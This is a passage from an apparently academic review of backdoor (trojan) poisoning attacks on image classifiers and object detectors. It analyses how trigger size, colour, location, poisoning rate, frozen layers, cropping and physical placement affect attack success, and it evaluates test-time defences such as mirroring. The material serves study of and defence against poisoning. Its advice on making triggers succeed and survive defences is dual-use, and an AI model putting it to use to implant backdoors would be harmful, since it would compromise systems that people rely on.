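Patch size often determined whether the attack succeeded. With black patches in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 1%, success on ResNet-152 rose from 40% to over 90% when the patch's side grew from 6% to 8% of the image's side. On MNIST, white patches of 4% and 6% in the bottom left corner succeeded about 10% of the time on AlexNet, which is chance level for ten classes, while 8% patches reached up to 80%. These jumps are steep, since going from 6% to 8% adds less than 0.3% of the image's area to the patch. They look more like a threshold than a steady increase, although three sizes are too few to locate the threshold.

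Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size contributes more to attack success than the poisoning rate. They compare plots of individual settings, and the result of such a comparison depends on how widely each factor varies. A study that tried rates from 0.01% to 50% would probably have found a large effect of the rate. Here the comparison is reasonably fair if size means area, because the patch's area and the poisoning rate both increase fourfold from their lowest to their highest values.

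The effect of the poisoning rate also depends on patch size. Raising the rate could increase success drastically with white 4% patches in the centre, but it made almost no difference with 8% patches. Within this range, an attacker who can alter only a few images can partly compensate by using a larger patch.

Triggers that cover the whole image needed more altered images than patches did. Abad and colleagues tested two on the same networks. SSBA hides a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and WaNet warps the picture slightly. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% success and WaNet at most 12%. At 2%, SSBA reached 90% and WaNet 59%, while the best patch reached 99%.

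### Location and colour

No location was best on all three datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches of 4% and 6% did about equally well in all four corners and worse in the centre, where success was mostly around 10% on every network except AlexNet. At 8%, location hardly mattered. On TinyImageNet, central patches worked, but corner patches mostly had a success rate near 0%.

The failure of corner patches on TinyImageNet doesn't have a good explanation yet. Central patches on MNIST and CIFAR-10 compete with the object, which is usually in the middle, and Abad and colleagues suggest that TinyImageNet differs because its objects are less centred. That could explain why the centre isn't a bad location on TinyImageNet, but not why the corners fail. Another possibility is that a central patch influences more cells of the last feature map than a corner patch does, which might matter when the filters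 can't adapt. But then the centre should have been the best location on CIFAR-10 too.

The effect of colour is easier to understand, because a patch has to differ from what is normally there. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image replaces black pixels with black pixels, so $x' = x$ and the network sees only a digit with the wrong label, with no trigger to learn. White patches in the same corners stand out and work well. In the centre, where the digit's white strokes meet the black background, neither black nor white patches had much effect below 8%.

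Colour also mattered in photographs, which have no uniform background. In the centre of CIFAR-10 images, small black and white patches failed on every network except AlexNet, while green ones worked. Green was also the most effective colour in the centre of TinyImageNet images. The main exception to the failure in the corners was a green 8% patch, which reached up to 40% success. Contrast with the data probably explains this too, because black shadows and white skies are common in photographs and a flat square of one particular green is not. This is an inference, since Abad and colleagues tested only one green and did not measure how common each colour was.

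White patches did better than black ones on GoogLeNet. With the smallest patch and the lowest poisoning rate, success on CIFAR-10 rose from about 10% with a black patch to almost 90% with a white one. These two patches were also in different corners, but small patches in the same corner gave a similar result. The difference is as large as any produced by changing the patch size. So size matters more than the poisoning rate, but it isn't necessarily the most important property of a patch.

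### Clean accuracy

Poisoning lowered average clean accuracy by less than one point in almost every case. The table gives the drop at the lowest and highest poisoning rates:

| Network | CIFAR-10: untouched | Drop at 0.5% | Drop at 2% | TinyImageNet: untouched | Drop at 0.5% | Drop at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.2% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 21.7% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 92.5% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 70.1% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
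| ResNet-152 | 96.9% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 84.0% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| VGG-19 | 93.0% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 72.7% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

On MNIST, no network lost more than 0.7 points, and VGG-19 gained 0.2.

These small differences are more reliable than those from the single runs on ImageNet. Each trojaned average on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet covers 225 networks (three sizes, five locations, three colours and five repeats), so chance differences between runs mostly cancel out. The averages for untouched networks cover only five networks each, so they are less certain. VGG-19's drop of 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 could still be due to chance, but ResNet-152's drop of 2.1 points on TinyImageNet is too large for that.

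The averages combine all patch sizes, locations and colours, so they don't show whether a larger patch reduces accuracy more than a small one. Something about the patch may matter, because some trojaned networks lost much more accuracy than others. The spread among ResNet-152 networks on TinyImageNet is 0.2 points without poisoning and 1.0 points at a poisoning rate of 2%.

Much of the 2.1-point loss may come from failed attacks rather than working trojans, since most corner patches on TinyImageNet didn't work. A network that doesn't learn the trigger still trains on the stamped images, which then act as photographs with wrong labels. Comparing successful and failed attacks at the same poisoning rate would test this. Abad and colleagues instead suggest that ResNet-152 is more sensitive to small changes in the data because it is the most accurate of the four networks on this dataset.

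### Why AlexNet resisted

AlexNet was the hardest network to trojan. When Abad and colleagues froze everything except its last layer, attack success was close to zero. They then unfroze the network step by step on MNIST and CIFAR-10, from the output back towards the input. Attack success stayed low at first, then rose sharply once enough of the network could change.

For the main experiment they settled on retraining all three fully connected layers and freezing the convolutional ones, though one passage says they also unfroze part of the convolutional layers. Most attacks on AlexNet still failed. Large patches worked in some settings, such as white patches on MNIST. Patches in the centre of CIFAR-10 images also worked, and small black and white patches there succeeded only on AlexNet.

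Retraining this much of AlexNet lowered clean accuracy even without a trojan. Networks that had never trained on a stamped image had a clean accuracy on TinyImageNet of about 46% with the layers frozen and 21.7% after retraining. This indirectly supports the idea that further training, and not only the trigger, lowered the accuracy of Lin and colleagues' AlexNets.

Making more layers trainable helps the attack on AlexNet without adding any neurons, so the network's size alone doesn't explain its resistance. Abad and colleagues suspect dropout, which switches off randomly chosen values during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. AlexNet and VGG-19 have very similar fully connected layers, but AlexNet applies dropout before the first two and VGG-19 applies it after them. In AlexNet, dropout therefore acts directly on the last feature map and could erase part of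 the signal from a small patch. Abad and colleagues say they are not certain of this explanation, and they did not test it, for example by training AlexNet without dropout.

Batch normalisation might be a simpler explanation. The other three networks have batch-normalisation layers throughout, which remained trainable. These layers can strengthen or weaken the output of every filter, so training could still adjust the frozen filters' influence in favour of the trigger. AlexNet has no such layers, so freezing its filters fixed its feature maps completely. This explanation would fit the results of the unfreezing experiment, but it is also untested. Freezing the batch-normalisation layers of VGG-19 would be an easy way to test it.

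VGG-19 was usually the easiest network to trojan, especially at low poisoning rates. Abad and colleagues attribute this to its large capacity, which lets it store more patterns from few examples, but most of that capacity was in frozen filters, which couldn't store anything about the trigger.

They also conclude that trojans are easier to implant when a network trains from scratch. They base this on how AlexNet behaved as more layers became trainable, but those AlexNets still started from ImageNet weights.

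### Other tests of size, shape and opacity

Researchers had previously varied individual properties of triggers. In 2018 Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of optimised patch, all much larger than the patches above. In a 2021 master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, Koffas tested triggers in images, text and sound. Larger triggers were more successful in almost all cases, and the effect of position depended on the network. Koffas later worked on the factorial experiment, which had similar results for images.

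Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, compared kinds of trigger at a single size. They tested a black square 22 pixels wide, placed either near the top left corner or at random, and two faint patterns that cover the whole image. One is a set of grey waves, and the other is built from directions in which the training images vary little. They made each pattern as strong as they could without it becoming obvious to the eye.

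The experiments used three networks, including ResNet-50, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on about 4,200 flower photographs at 224×224 pixels. Both square triggers succeeded more often than the overlays on the flowers, while the waves and the fixed square did best on CIFAR-10. Several combinations of network and trigger succeeded more than 60% of the time. The choice of trigger barely affected clean accuracy.

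*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested eight ways of implanting a trojan, mostly on CIFAR-10. Each result is an average over ten trojaned networks. The size and transparency tests limited the loss of clean accuracy to 3%, which makes the success rates easier to compare.

Widening the patch from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised success by less than 10% for most attacks. This can be consistent with the strong effect of size in the factorial experiment, because these patches span 6% to 16% of the side of a 32×32 image, and most of that range is above the sizes where Abad and colleagues found the steepest changes.

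Transparency mattered more. For most attacks, success dropped sharply once the patch was more than 60% transparent ($M$ below 0.4 in the stamping formula). Pang and colleagues report that many attacks exceeded 95% success with a single fully opaque pixel and a permitted accuracy loss of 5%.

They also compared a 3×3 square with nine pixels scattered over the image, both 80% transparent. Scattering the pixels raised the success rate of ordinary stamping from 72.4% to 97.6%. A likely reason is that nine isolated dots are harder to confuse with natural image content than one faint square. Pang and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater freedom to optimise a trigger without a fixed shape, but ordinary stamping doesn't optimise the trigger.

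Another test varied the share of stamped images while keeping the trigger the same. A slightly larger loss of clean accuracy came with a much larger gain in attack success, so the trade-off for a given trigger favours the attacker.

Pang and colleagues found that ResNet was the easiest type of network to trojan and VGG the hardest, the reverse of the order in the factorial experiment. ResNet's design lets features pass easily from one layer to the next, and they suggest it does the same for the trigger. Frozen filters may have caused the reversal, but the two studies also differ in network depth, triggers and training.

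### Why corner patches worked on ImageNet but failed on TinyImageNet

In the corners of ImageNet photographs, Lin and colleagues' grey squares succeeded 98–100% of the time. Corner patches on TinyImageNet mostly failed, although its photographs come from the same collection and the networks see them at the same width of 224 pixels. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | ImageNet networks | TinyImageNet networks |
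|---|---|---|
| Width of the square | 20 to 60 pixels | 9 to 18 pixels |
| Who controls training | the attacker | the victim |
| Frozen layers | none mentioned | most |
| Share of images stamped | unknown | 0.5% to 2% |
| Choice of stamped images | new in every batch | fixed before training |

The largest patch on TinyImageNet is narrower than the smallest on ImageNet, so the results don't contradict each other. Abad and colleagues tested patches up to 18 pixels wide, and green corner patches began to work at that width. A 20-pixel patch might have succeeded on their frozen networks, but this is an inference, and it would require a large jump in attack success from only about a quarter more area.

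A result from Pang and colleagues suggests that size isn't the main reason the 18-pixel patch mostly failed on TinyImageNet. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, also 224 pixels wide, an opaque 3×3 patch with 1/36 of the area succeeded 90% of the time with ordinary stamping. They retrained a clean ResNet-18 and don't mention freezing any layers for this attack. Their task was easier, with ten classes instead of 200, but patch size can't explain why the smaller patch did better.

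Frozen layers are the more likely cause. Results from AlexNet also support this, since corner patches succeeded 99% of the time when Lin and colleagues retrained the network and close to 0% when Abad and colleagues trained only its last layer. But the tests of unfreezing covered only AlexNet, with MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it is an inference that freezing also caused the failures of VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet on TinyImageNet. One could test this by putting the same 18-pixel patch in the corner of TinyImageNet images and training all of ResNet-152's layers.

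Starting from a pretrained network does little by itself to hinder the attack. Pang and colleagues found that ordinary stamping succeeded 72.4% of the time when they retrained a clean network and 76.9% when they trained one from scratch.

How the stamped images are added to training probably also matters. Ordinary stamping succeeded 59.3% of the time when Pang and colleagues mixed the stamped images into the dataset beforehand, and 72.4% when they added stamped images to every batch, as Lin and colleagues did. The number of stamped images may matter too. Truong and colleagues' 22-pixel squares were much less reliable than the smallest ImageNet patch, despite being slightly larger, and each flower experiment had fewer than 100 stamped images.

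### Size and colour in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Two recent studies varied the size or colour of triggers for detectors. They aren't direct evidence about classifiers, but they are useful checks on the results above.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, placed coloured squares at random positions on traffic signs. Their attacker controls training and adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector still recognises a stamped sign. One version of the attack makes the detector give the sign a chosen wrong label, and the other makes it miss the sign. They tested five triggers on two detectors, FCOS and DINO:

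| Trigger | FCOS: wrong label | FCOS: sign missed | DINO: wrong label | DINO: sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 93.1% | 83.7% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| Green | 98.2% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| Red | 97.2% | 93.0% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Yellow | 97.5% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Multicoloured | 97.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 96.0% |

Dunnett and colleagues call the effect of appearance minimal. That is fair for four of the triggers, which are within four points of each other in every column, but blue is lowest everywhere and trails green by almost 13 points in one case. They included red and yellow because these colours are more likely to blend into traffic signs, yet both did better than blue, so contrast with the data doesn't obviously predict the order here.

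Colour may matter less in this study because the attack is so strong. The attacker changes the loss and stamps an object in half of the training images, whereas the large colour effects on CIFAR-10 appeared with small patches, frozen filters and few stamped images. Clean accuracy also changed little with colour, except that the multicoloured square lowered DINO's score from 53.5 to 49.3 in the wrong-label attack.

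Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, varied size. They attacked Grounding DINO, a detector that searches a picture for whatever objects a text names. The attacker leaves its weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional inputs, called prompts, together with the pixels of the trigger. The prompts can go into the part that processes the text, the part that processes the image, or both. On a dataset of vehicles, the share of stamped objects that the detector labelled "bus" was:

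| Trigger width relative to the object's box | Text prompts only | Image prompts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 76% | 90% |
| 10% | 13% | 66% | 75% |
| 5% | 6% | 62% | 75% |

Shrinking the trigger almost eliminated the success of the text-only attack but lowered the success of the two attacks with image prompts by only about 15 points. With text prompts alone, training can't change how the detector processes the image before the text comes in, much as it couldn't change the frozen filters in the factorial experiment. Small triggers may therefore depend especially on the attacker's ability to change how a network processes images. Accuracy on clean images showed no consistent trend with trigger size. As the trigger shrank, the detector's score fell from 65.0 to 63.3 with both kinds of prompt but rose from 64.4 to 65.3 with image prompts alone.

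## Tests that move or alter the trigger after training

Lin and colleagues compared fixed and random patch placement, but always tested with the placement used in training. Their results therefore don't show whether a trojan trained on a corner patch still works when the patch is somewhere else.

Most tests in this section change the trigger only after training. In the stamping formula, training uses one mask $M$, and a test can use a different mask $M'$. An attacker who pastes the patch into a digital file can always match the training position, but one who holds a sticker up to a camera can't match it exactly. A program that crops or flips incoming pictures may also break the match by accident.

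### Moving, dimming and flipping a small patch

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the trigger was in that corner, but less than 50% of the time when they moved it by two or three pixels. These rates exclude test images that already belonged to the target class, which would otherwise set a floor of 10%.

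A shift of two or three pixels is less than a tenth of the image's width but large relative to the 3×3 trigger, which no longer overlaps its old position after moving three pixels sideways. The experiment used one patch size, so it's unclear whether a 20-pixel patch on ImageNet would tolerate a shift of only three pixels or one of nearly 20.

Attack success dropped sharply as Li and colleagues darkened the trigger's grey pixels from 128 towards 0, but brightening them towards 255 made no difference. A likely reason is that the trigger's other pixels stayed black, so darkening the grey ones reduces the contrast until the pattern becomes a plain black square, while brightening them increases it.

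Other changes in appearance had little effect on attack success. In a later test on a ResNet-34 trained with a black and white square as the trigger, altering the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of the whole picture left attack success at 100%, as did random noise strong enough to lower clean accuracy from 94.1% to 36.4%. However, this trojan tolerated very little movement.

Li and colleagues turned this weakness into a defence. The user transforms every incoming picture before classifying it, without needing to know whether it contains a trigger. One version mirrors the picture left to right, which moves a patch from the bottom right corner to the bottom left. The other shrinks the picture by a few pixels and puts it at a random position in a black frame of the original size. The table gives the results for the black and white square:

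| Change to every test image | VGG-19: clean accuracy | VGG-19: attack success | ResNet-34: clean accuracy | ResNet-34: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Mirrored | 91.0% | 1.1% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels and padded | 87.6% | 1.6% | 91.4% | 1.5% |

Mirroring lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, while shrinking lowers it by 4.3 points on VGG-19 and 2.7 on ResNet-34. Mirroring would probably lower it more on pictures where left and right matter, such as traffic signs with arrows. Mirroring also fails to stop the attack if the trigger is symmetrical. Against a clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger on VGG-19, attack success was 95.7% with mirroring and 3.7% with shrinking by four pixels.

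Shrinking by only two pixels left attack success at 22.7% on VGG-19 and 14.9% on ResNet-34. A 30×30 picture fits into a 32×32 frame in nine positions, and only one keeps the trigger in the corner. If all positions are equally likely and the trojan works only when the trigger is exactly in the corner, success should be about 11%, so the trigger must still have worked after some of the smaller shifts. Shrinking by four pixels allows 25 positions, which would give 4% under the same assumptions. The measured rates for four pixels are even lower, probably because shrinking also blurs the trigger and reduces its width to about 2.6 pixels.

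### Training on varied placements

A trojan trained with the patch in one position may still work when the patch is elsewhere. If every stamped training image has the patch in the bottom right corner, the rules "there is a patch" and "there is a patch in the bottom right corner" fit the training data about equally well. The second may fit better, because clean photographs contain patch-like details in other places and keep their ordinary labels. If the stamped training images instead have the patch in many places, all with the same target label, only the first rule fits.

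Li and colleagues tested this by randomly mirroring, shrinking and shifting the stamped images during training. Attack success with the black and white square was then 100% on both networks, whether or not they transformed the test images. They applied the same changes to the clean training images because otherwise the black borders left by shrinking could also have become a trigger.

These networks had trained on pictures shrunk by up to four pixels, and attack success fell steeply when the test pictures shrank by more than that. Varied training also seems to require more stamped images. In the clean-label attack, which altered far fewer pictures, it lowered success on unmodified triggers from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19. This resembles the ImageNet result, where random placement lowered success only for the smallest square. In both cases, a weak signal becomes harder to learn when it moves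 around.

### Why location matters although the filters slide

A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position in an image, so a patch should produce the same response wherever it lies. In real networks, border handling, downsampling and fully connected layers interfere with this.

At the edge of an image, part of a filter extends past the border, and most networks fill the missing area with zeros (zero padding). Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, explain how this reveals location. For example, a 5×5 filter might respond two pixels above and to the left of any bright dot. The response to a dot in the bottom right corner lands inside the feature map, but the response to a dot in the top left corner would land outside it, so it disappears. The network can therefore tell the two corners apart even if the next layer keeps only the largest response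 in the map. In their experiment, a network with a single filter of this size did so perfectly.

Deeper networks can use the border from far away, because each layer spreads the border's influence further inwards. ResNet-18 could still distinguish two locations that were each 128 pixels from the nearest border, which is further than any pixel in a 224×224 image can be (at most 112 pixels).

Another experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert resembles the trojan setting. They trained a small network to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, one arrangement always appeared near the top of the picture and the other near the bottom, although the order of the colours was enough to solve the task. The network's accuracy was 99.8% on test pictures with the same heights and 8.4% on pictures with the heights swapped. A version with wider padding, which applies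 every filter weight to every pixel, scored 89.7% on both. The first network therefore used location because location predicted the label in training.

Networks trained normally on ImageNet also encode information about location. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and trained one small extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from their feature maps, in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* The correlation between predicted and true position was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the extra layer received only the raw image. Removing the zero padding from VGG-16 lowered its correlation to 0.38.

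Researchers disagree about whether a network without padding can encode position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that it can't. Yet the unpadded network in the red and green experiment relied completely on location, with an accuracy of 0.2% after the swap. Filters without padding can't be centred on the outermost pixels, so they still treat the border differently from the middle. AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all use padding, so the disagreement matters little for them.

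Padding also makes some locations weaker than others. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, note that a 3×3 filter with one pixel of padding uses a corner pixel in four of its positions and an interior pixel in nine. The gap grows from layer to layer, so a corner patch has fewer paths to the output. Training can compensate for this, but not when the filters are frozen, which may be part of why corner patches failed on TinyImageNet. In ResNets with 224×224 inputs, the downsampling layers also use padding only at the top and left, so the four corners of a picture are not equivalent in ResNet-50. Lin and colleagues tested only the bottom right corner.

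Downsampling also makes a network sensitive to small shifts, because a layer that keeps every second position can keep a sharp response in one picture and drop it after the picture moves by one pixel. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 each halve the width five times, from 224 to 7. Even without border effects, their last feature map is guaranteed to shift exactly with the picture only if the picture moves by a multiple of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of about one shift in a thousand.

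Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's top prediction. The rate was 6.2% for VGG-16 and 6.1% for ResNet-50 in one software library, and 5% and 14% in another. ImageNet training includes many shifted pictures, but they argue that this makes a network tolerant of shifts only in pictures similar to those it trained on. If so, training would do little to make a network tolerant of shifts in a patch that was always in one corner.

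Fully connected layers depend most directly on location, because in VGG-16 and AlexNet they have separate weights for each cell of the last feature map. If training links the target label to a response in the bottom right cell, the same response in the top left cell is multiplied by different weights, which training may never have adjusted for the trigger.

### What this predicts for AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50

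AlexNet and VGG-16 should depend more than ResNet-50 on the trigger appearing exactly where it did in training, because of their fully connected layers. If so, a trojan trained with the trigger in one corner would often fail in VGG-16 when the trigger is moved to the opposite corner, but would work more often in ResNet-50.

ResNet-50 may be sensitive to location, however. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed a small picture in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. Like ResNet-50, the network averages each channel over all positions before classifying the image, yet it was 100% accurate on grids of up to 7×7. This is possible if different channels respond to different parts of the grid, because averaging keeps the channels separate. Shuffling the channels after averaging reduced accuracy on the 7×7 grid to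 21%.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BATT*, used a shift as the trigger. They moved 5% of the training pictures six pixels to the right and gave them the target label, while other pictures moved by up to three pixels and kept their true labels. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against a ResNet-18, and clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. In the same attack on traffic signs, success dropped when the test shift differed from six pixels, although nearby values still worked fairly often. Shifting a picture usually leaves an empty strip at its edge, so the network may have detected the width of the strip rather than the position of the object.

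The CIFAR-10 results don't support a large advantage for averaging. Moving the trigger by a few pixels defeated the attack on both ResNet-34 and VGG-19, and after shrinking by two pixels, attack success was lower on ResNet-34. But these results aren't a fair test of flattening, because VGG-19 halves a 32-pixel image five times, down to a single cell, so it has no grid to flatten and no separate weights for different corners.

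The prediction for ImageNet is therefore untested. One could test it by taking the corner-trained networks of Lin and colleagues and sliding the grey square over a grid of positions. If the networks still exist, this needs no further training. Success should be high near the trained corner in all three types, so the test would mainly measure how quickly it falls with distance.

### How cropping and flipping change a corner patch

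Whether a trigger stays in one place during training depends on when the attacker stamps it. ImageNet training usually takes a random crop of each picture, enlarges it to 224×224 pixels and mirrors half of the results. A patch stamped after these steps is always the same size and in the same corner, while a patch stamped before them goes through them along with the picture.

Take a 224×224 picture with a 20×20 patch in the bottom right corner, and suppose the training program cuts out a square 160 pixels wide. Enlarging the crop multiplies all lengths by 1.4. There are three possible outcomes:

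- The crop includes the whole bottom right corner. The patch becomes 28 pixels wide and covers about twice its original share of the image. If the program then mirrors the picture, the patch moves to the bottom left.
- The crop stops 10 pixels short of the right and bottom edges. Only a quarter of the patch remains, and it becomes a 14×14 square.
- The crop comes from the middle of the picture. The patch is gone, but the picture keeps its target label, so a harvester without any trigger is now labelled "tench".

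The last outcome is by far the most common. A crop of width $w$ can start at $N-w+1$ positions along each side of a picture of width $N$. At least one column of a patch of width $s$ survives in $s$ of those positions, and the same holds for rows. With every position equally likely, the chance that some of the patch remains is

$$P = \left(\frac{s}{N-w+1}\right)^2$$

as long as $N-w+1$ is at least $s$. For the 20-pixel patch this gives:

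| Width of the crop | Width of a complete patch after enlarging | Some of the patch remains | Patch disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 20 pixels | 100% | 0% |
| 200 pixels | 22 pixels | 64% | 36% |
| 160 pixels | 28 pixels | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 112 pixels | 40 pixels | 3.1% | 96.9% |

A 160-pixel crop keeps the whole patch in only one of 4,225 positions. Real crops vary in size and needn't be square, so these figures are simplified, but a patch right at the edge is the worst case. A patch in the centre would survive far more often.

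Stamping the trigger before cropping should make the real poisoning rate lower than the stated one. At a stated rate of 1% and with 160-pixel crops, only about 0.1% of the pictures that reach the network show any part of the trigger. Most of the other poisoned pictures are just mislabelled, which could reduce clean accuracy. But the surviving patches vary in size and place, so the trojan may tolerate more movement of the patch after training. Mirroring alone would train the network to respond to the patch in either bottom corner, so mirroring the test images would no longer be a defence.

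This probably explains part of the sensitivity that Li and colleagues found. They cropped each CIFAR-10 picture, with shifts of up to four pixels, before adding the trigger, so the trigger never moved in training. If they had added the trigger first, the same crops would have moved it by up to four pixels, more than the two or three that later defeated the attack.

An attacker who only supplies altered pictures has to stamp them before cropping, because the victim's program does the cropping. Lin and colleagues stamped pictures batch by batch, so they probably did it after any cropping. If so, their results for corner patches describe an exact match between the training and test triggers. Cropping can also remove most of a patch from a test picture. A common procedure resizes the picture's shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224 square. If the picture is square and a 20×20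 patch is already in the corner at that size, only 4×4 pixels of the patch remain. Papers should therefore state when the patch was added in both training and testing, because two studies of "a corner patch" may otherwise have trained on very different triggers.

### Larger triggers on faces

Small patches may be unusually fragile. *Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) examined two trojaned networks that Liu and colleagues had released with their 2018 attack, one for recognising 2,622 people and one for estimating age. The triggers are optimised squares blended into the picture at 70% opacity. Pasquini and Böhme shifted, resized, rotated, recoloured and partly covered the triggers without retraining the networks.

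The face recognition trojan succeeded 89% of the time with the unaltered trigger, and its success rate usually fell steadily as the changes grew. Shrinking the trigger lowered success more than enlarging it. Covering its inner or upper left part lowered success more than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere, so the network relied more on some parts of the pattern than others. Changes too small to see never brought success below 50%.

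Shifting the trigger towards the centre of the picture increased success, except in the age network. Success also peaked when the shift was a multiple of eight pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suspected JPEG compression, which processes pictures in 8×8 blocks, but leaving out the compression after stamping changed success by less than two percentage points for any shift. They did not test another possible cause, downsampling. After three halvings of the resolution, a shift of eight pixels is exactly one step on the feature map.

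The age network gave the target label to at least 40% of pictures even when the trigger was completely covered, because almost all of its ordinary mistakes were pictures wrongly given that label. A fall in that rate from about 85% to 40% therefore means that the trigger has stopped working.

### Printed triggers and cameras

In a photograph, a trigger's size depends on the camera's distance, its shape on the viewing angle, and its colours on the lighting. Li and colleagues photographed printed CIFAR-10 pictures from near and far. The network trained on a fixed trigger gave the true label for every photograph they show, while the one trained on varied placements gave the target label. They show only a few photographs and report no success rate.

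Printed triggers did much better in the face experiment. Eight volunteers held a printed copy beside their faces in front of a webcam, and attack success was similar to that of a digital trigger in the same position, though the network was less confident. The volunteers lined up the print with a frame on the screen, which kept its size and position close to those intended. The experiment shows that a trojan can still work despite the effects of printing and lighting, but it provides less evidence about uncontrolled placement.

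In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) used objects on people's faces as triggers for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet. With most objects, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time once enough training pictures contained them. A black earring worked less often as it was moved off the face, so a trigger's position relative to what is being classified can matter, as well as its position in the picture.

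Studies of object detectors found similar limits. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) filmed a T-shirt with a face printed on it as the trigger, and the attack worked better at short distances and narrow angles. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) filmed triggers from one to five metres away and at angles from 15° to 165°. They attribute the poor results of ordinary triggers to training with one fixed pattern. When detectors were trained on many edited pictures of basketballs, a real basketball used as the trigger kept a high success rate across distances and angles. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested printed stickers against models that link pictures and text, and reports that ordinary patch triggers weakened sharply when the sticker was at an angle or the target was off-centre.

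### Sliding a trigger across an object detector

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how far a trigger can move from its trained location and still work. They attacked DETR, a detector that passes a ResNet's feature maps through a transformer, which lets every part of the picture influence every other. In the main experiment, they stamped a 50×50 trigger in the top left corner of 640×640 training pictures. They then moved it across the test pictures in 50-pixel steps and averaged the success rates over the 144 positions.

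An attack meant to make the detector label every object "person" succeeded 85.2% of the time with the trigger at the trained position, but only 4.5% of the time on average across all 144 positions. The effect of location varied with the attacker's goal. Two versions of an attack meant to make the detector report objects that don't exist averaged 27% and 58% success across positions.

Changing the trigger's size also lowered the response rate. A detector trained on a 50-pixel trigger responded 87% of the time at that size, about 70% when the trigger was 100 pixels wide, and less than 10% when it was 10 pixels wide. As with the face trigger, shrinking it lowered the rate more than enlarging it did.

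Liu, Qiao and colleagues then varied the trigger's location, size and viewing angle during training, using photographs of a mug. Average success over all positions in the "person" attack rose from 4.5% to 82.6%, while success in the top left corner hardly changed, at 84.7%. The detector's score on clean images also stayed almost the same, at 72.2 without a trojan, 70.5 with the fixed trigger and 70.2 with the varied one.

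This comparison can't separate the effect of location because all three properties varied together. In a smaller experiment that tests location more cleanly, alternating the trigger between two locations during training raised average success from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the pair. The trigger still worked mainly near those two locations.

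## Poisoning experiments in which the attacker controls only some training images

An attacker who supplies only some of the training data gives the victim a fixed set of altered images, and the victim then chooses the network, the cropping and the number of passes through the data. The attacker can't keep adjusting the training until the trojan works, as an attacker who runs it can. Lin and colleagues, for example, stamped new photographs in every batch, and Ji and colleagues tuned the weight that training gave to stamped images. An attacker who only supplies data usually can't measure the attack's success until the victim has finished training.

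That leaves two main things to adjust: how much each altered image teaches the network about the trigger, and how many altered images there are. A simplified calculation shows why one can partly replace the other. Suppose that only the last layer trains, and that the trigger adds a vector $s\,u$ to the features this layer receives. Here $u$ has length 1, $s$ is the trigger's strength, and ordinary images have almost no $u$ in their features. The network starts by giving stamped images the target label with probability $p$. One training step on $m$ of them, with learning rate $\eta$, then changes the target label's weights along $u$ by about $\eta\,m\,(1-p)\,s$. If the attacker stamps a test image with a trigger of strength $s'$, the target label's score rises by about

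$$\eta\, m\,(1-p)\, s\, s'$$

Doubling the number of images has the same effect as doubling the trigger's strength $s$ in training. If the attacker uses the same trigger in training and testing, its strength matters at both stages, so doubling it has more effect than doubling the number of images. Adding images can only partly make up for a weaker trigger, because $p$ approaches 1 as the network learns the stamped images, and after that more images add little. A larger patch is usually a stronger trigger, but doubling its width needn't double $s$. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reports that success can fall once the training trigger is too strong.

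### Patch size and number of images on AlexNet

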